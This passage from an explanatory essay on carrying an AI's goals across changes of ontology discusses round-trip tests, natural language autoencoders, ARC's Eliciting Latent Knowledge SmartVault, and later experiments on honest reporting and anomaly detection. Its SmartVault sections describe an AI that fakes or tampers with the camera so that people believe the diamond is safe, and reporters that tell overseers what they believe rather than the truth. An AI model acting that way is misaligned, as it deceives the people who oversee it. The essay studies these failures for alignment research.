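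De Blanc described the products in both directions as close to the identity matrix, which would return every goal unchanged. That is fair for round trips that start in the old corridor, but not for those that start in the new one. New cell 3 maps back to itself with a probability of only 0.276, and more often to cell 2 or cell 4. An agent's goal of standing in cell 3 would return as (0, 0.270, 0.276, 0.283, 0), and the agent would walk to cell 4. The old ontology could not describe the middle of a five-cell corridor, so a poor result on this round trip shows where the old goal gives the least guidance.

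The result depends on the return map as much as on the translation. If somebody interprets the second-cell goal as "second from the left" and gives value only to new cell 2, the goal comes back as (0, 0.715, 0, 0), which is the original on a smaller scale and so leads to the same choices. If they interpret it as "third from the right" and give value only to new cell 3, it comes back as (0, 0.270, 0.283, 0), which favours the wrong cell. The first interpretation does better only because φ⁻¹ places the old second cell mostly in new cell 2, so the result doesn't settle which end to count from.

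A translation can also pass the round-trip test perfectly and still be wrong. If φ swaps the real diamond with the counterfeit and φ⁻¹ swaps them back, every goal returns unchanged.

Language models provide a real case of this. Bogdan, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which pair two language models. The first describes another model's activation (a list of numbers from inside the network) in English, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, and the descriptions mostly read like plausible accounts of what the network represents.

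In the experiments in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, such a pair started with entirely implausible descriptions. After training, it rebuilt activations nearly as well as a pair that had started with plausible ones, yet 99.3% of its statements were implausible. The two halves had in effect learned a shared code. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue more generally in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a successful round trip shows that a description contains enough information to identify the activation, but does not show that the description is true.

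More training doesn't fix this by itself. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that with more training, descriptions became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also included more details that the context didn't support. Chen's alternative rewards a description for narrowing down the whole range of activations that fit it, which slowed the growth of unsupported details. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) checked descriptions against outside facts, such as whether a misleading hint had influenced the model. Scores on all their tests rose early in training, but some later fell. The round-trip score could have kept improving throughout, so a check against outside facts is worth adding.

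### Two routes to the same ontology

Suppose a cleaning robot sorts squares into three states (dirty, clean and dry, and clean but wet) and values them at (0, 1, 0), because its owner doesn't want to slip. Its successor distinguishes the same three states, so a direct translation keeps (0, 1, 0). But the company released a cheap model in between that merges the last two states into "clean". If the translator averages their values, "clean" is worth 0.5. Both kinds of clean square then get this value in the successor, so the goal arrives as (0, 0.5, 0.5).

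The successor will still clean floors, but it has no reason to dry them. Changing the weights doesn't help. If 90% of clean squares are dry and the translator accounts for that, the translated goal is (0, 0.9, 0.9), and the successor is just as indifferent to water.

Comparing the two routes exposes the loss even if nobody remembers what the owner wanted, while comparing the successor with the cheap model wouldn't, because those two agree perfectly. A company that updates its products every year should therefore keep the original goal and translate it directly from time to time.

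Comparing routes can also catch the swapped diamonds if engineers repeat the search for φ from many random starting points and get both answers. The disagreement shows that the models don't settle the question, but it doesn't show which answer is right. Agreement is weaker evidence because routes can share a flaw. For example, two routes that both pass through the low-compute model will both give (0, 0.5, 0.5).

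### Letting the successor try hard

An agent that searches for the best plan tends to find the errors in its goal, so engineers can use the search as a test. If the agent counts an unusual kind of glass as diamond, the engineers will find out as soon as they ask for its highest-rated plan, which they don't have to carry out. They can also gradually raise the number of plans the agent compares. If, as the number rises, the top plans score higher on the new goal but lower on the old one, the translation has failed.

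This works if whoever judges the plans can tell glass from diamond. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report by the Alignment Research Center, describes a system whose plans are too complicated for its judges to understand. The system runs the SmartVault, a building full of devices for protecting a diamond. The system's predictor takes a possible series of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People rate the predicted videos, and the system looks for actions that lead to videos they like. Some of those actions keep the diamond safe, but others produce equally good videos by replacing it with a convincing fake or tampering with the camera.

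If the predictor can predict what the camera will show after the tampering, it must in some sense represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore wanted to train a "reporter", an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People would train it on cases they understand and hope that its answers will also be truthful in cases they don't understand.

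Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. A "direct translator" translates the predictor's representation into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. A "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would believe.

| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
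|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in plain view | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it off on camera | No | No |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | No | Yes |

People can't add the last case to the training data with the right answer unless they have another way to find out about the theft. If they add it with the wrong answer, the human simulator fits the data better than the honest reporter does.

For a goal about the diamond, the map φ we need is the direct translator. If φ is a human simulator instead, the goal of keeping the diamond safe becomes the goal of keeping people convinced that it is safe. The two goals match in every case people can check, so the test on old cases can't distinguish them.

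### Better data and stricter training

Christiano and colleagues looked for better training data. Somebody could secretly sabotage the vault and then label the video truthfully, which would catch a reporter that predicts what an ordinary observer believes. But a reporter that predicts what the best-informed person would believe could still pass, and it would miss tampering that relies on physics nobody knows. People could also try to adopt the predictor's model as their own, but the best model may contain nothing they recognise as a diamond. They would then have to translate the concept before they could label anything.

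"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also describes attempts to design training that prefers direct translators, the honest reporters, even when human simulators give the same answers. A human simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning, while a direct translator needs only definitions of our concepts in the predictor's terms, so a penalty for complexity might favour the direct translator. But those definitions get longer as the predictor's model moves further from ours, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. With a large enough predictor, the penalty would favour the human simulator.

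Another idea was to penalise reporters for waiting until the predictor has computed the final video, since an honest answer depends only on what happens to the diamond. Christiano and colleagues gave a counterexample in which a thief first rigs the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, it is already certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet certain whether the thief will take it. A dishonest reporter can therefore answer "safe" before an honest one has enough information to answer.

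The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a later suggestion to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. A reporter could satisfy this by using that state as a source of randomness to pick one of the many stories that fit the video.

Christiano and colleagues deliberately used a strict standard, rejecting a strategy as soon as they could imagine one plausible case in which it failed. Their counterexamples therefore don't show that ordinary training would usually produce a human simulator.

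Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a theorem that covers part of the worry in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They count an answer as honest if it is the most probable one under the agent's own model. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs as well as possible in all conditions will report what the evaluator believes. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an agent that reports the evaluator's beliefs, because the feedback never penalizes it for doing so.

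The theorem covers only training that doesn't prefer one capable agent to another, so it doesn't rule out methods that examine an agent's internals. It also assumes that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which makes the problem easier than it is for goal transport. Friedl and colleagues asked what would count as an honest answer to a question about a variable that matches nothing in the agent's model.

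### Experiments on honest answers

One approach is to look for the truth inside a model without using human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) has a model label examples itself by searching for labels that are consistent and help predict one another. On one task, this method reached 80% accuracy, as good as using the true labels, while people reached about 60%. This result is encouraging for concepts the model already has.

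The same experimenters then imagined someone who prefers whichever of two poems mentions the sun. The method failed, because the model's own idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. Many goals contain preferences this particular, and a successor can't recover them by being consistent.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested what happens when something else stands out more than the truth. They gave Llama models pairs of solutions to maths problems, one right and one wrong, and added a character who agreed with one at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation to one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. When the task was to judge whether politicians' statements were true, nearly all the methods followed political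 leaning more closely than truth.

The character's opinion is a simple version of the human simulator's answer, since both are somebody's belief about the facts. The experiment suggests that methods can pick up such a belief instead of the truth, although it used small additions to text, not plans designed to fool anyone.

Canavan and colleagues also mixed the maths solutions with political value judgements, which have no agreed answer. A good method should give extreme scores to the maths and middling scores to the politics. If a method were equally confident about both, maths would account for half of the spread in its scores. Maths accounted for less than 60% with every method that worked without labels or learned only from easier questions. This is a serious weakness for goal transport, where we want to know which cases the old goal does not settle.

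A different approach is to tell the model how good its evaluator is. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained a model to say whether a user had added two single-digit numbers correctly. They rewarded it with 1 point for catching a wrong answer and s points for agreeing with one, where s varied from 0.5 to 1.5. The prompt included a label for how easily the evaluator could be swayed. In testing, they used a label the model had never seen in training, for an evaluator who couldn't be swayed at all.

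The model agreed with 21.6% of the wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% after the same training without labels. That average covers six training runs that worked well and three that failed. Harris and colleagues knew the right answers and exactly how their reward was biased. In the vault, people would instead have to describe an evaluator who notices everything, and the model would have to predict what that evaluator would believe. It might do so using its own knowledge, or by predicting what a cleverer person would believe after watching the same video.

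Engineers may not need a truthful answer if they can get a warning. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, compared a model's internal activity on new inputs with its activity on trusted ones and flagged large differences. Their detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked on every model and task. Even a perfect anomaly detector would flag legitimate new behavior along with tampering, and much of what the successor does after a change of ontology will be new.

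### What a guaranteed method would imply

*Implications of automated ontology identification* supposes that there is a method guaranteed to produce a certain kind of reporter from some cases that people have labelled correctly. The reporter never outputs "yes" when the true answer is "no", and it correctly outputs "yes" in at least one case outside the labelled kind.

We can add that case to the labelled ones and run the method again to get another new case, and so on. If we can always find a predictor that computes something useful for the next step, the process can stop only when the reporter answers every case correctly. A few easy labels would then have determined the concept everywhere, including in situations where people would have to decide what they care about. The write-up raises the question of where the information about those values could have come from, since the labels only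 answered plain factual questions.

An example from the discussion shows why values matter. Suppose a surgical robot uses its reporter to check whether a dog is healthy. Moving or turning the dog doesn't affect its health. If the dog were mirrored down to the molecules, every organ would still look normal, but the dog would starve because it couldn't digest any food on Earth. A diamond mirrored the same way would be as good as the original. A reporter that has only geometric information has no basis for accepting the mirrored diamond but rejecting the mirrored dog.

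The argument isn't a proof of impossibility, as its proponents acknowledged. One commenter showed that the process could go on forever without the reporter learning anything interesting. Suppose the task is to recognise essays about astrology, and people have labelled all the easy essays up to a certain length. The reporter could gain new cases by ignoring one space at the end of an essay, then two, then three. Every step would satisfy the guarantee, but the reporter would never learn to classify harder essays.

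Small errors also add up. If each round has a 99% chance of adding only correct answers and the rounds are independent, the chance of no error after 100 rounds is about 37%. Other commenters objected that repetition can't create information that wasn't in the first labels. The reply was that this is the point of the argument and that the open question is how much information the first labels contain.

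The most practical objection is that borderline cases don't need a definite answer. If a plan would take the diamond apart and put it back together, the reporter can output "ambiguous", and the system can choose a plan under which the diamond is clearly still there. Defenders of the argument replied that deciding when to output "ambiguous" also takes knowledge of our values, as with the dog. This is true if the reporter has to identify exactly the cases that would trouble us. A more cautious reporter could reject anything unfamiliar, but it would also reject some good plans.

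Another commenter noticed that the argument begins with cases that have a definite answer, but its conclusion seems strange because of cases that may not have one. If we exclude the unclear cases from the start, as Christiano and colleagues did in their report, much of the strangeness goes away. A guaranteed method may therefore still be possible for guarding a diamond. But a system that has to count the votes of 25 copies can't always avoid borderline cases, and for such a goal the question of where the values come from remains.

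### Damaging the goal on purpose

A goal can arrive correctly and still have little hold on the successor, as happened with the profit goal in the investment fund. Goertzel planned experiments that would measure this hold by damaging copies of a system and timing their recovery.

Suppose copies of a system recover in 5, 10 and 15 minutes after losing 10%, 20% and 30% of the memories that support a value, but never recover after losing 40%. For this kind of damage, the value's "regenerative depth" lies between 30% and 40%. Goertzel wants to test whether such measurements are predictive by leaving a few kinds of damage out of the first round, then using the results to forecast how the system will respond to the omitted kinds.

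Repair of a value can also start from different surviving pieces, so Goertzel proposed checking that every route restores the same value. Suppose a cleaner can rebuild "clean floors" from memories of either complaints about crumbs or praise for a shiny kitchen. One route might give it a goal of removing crumbs and the other a goal of polishing. The repair rules can conflict in only a finite number of ways, so a program can check them all. If two routes restore different values, Goertzel concludes that the system never had one definite value.

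This check could be useful before a change of ontology as well as after it. The old cleaner removes crumbs and polishes in the same pass, so nobody has to choose between the two goals. A successor with separate tools for each job would have to choose, and running the check before the change could reveal the ambiguity while the owner is still there to ask.

Goertzel's July 2026 essay contains no results from either check, only a plan to run the first experiments soon. The checks could show how firmly a system holds a value, but not whether that value is the one someone meant to give it. A SmartVault whose goal has become keeping people convinced that the diamond is safe will score well if it recovers that goal quickly every time it is damaged.
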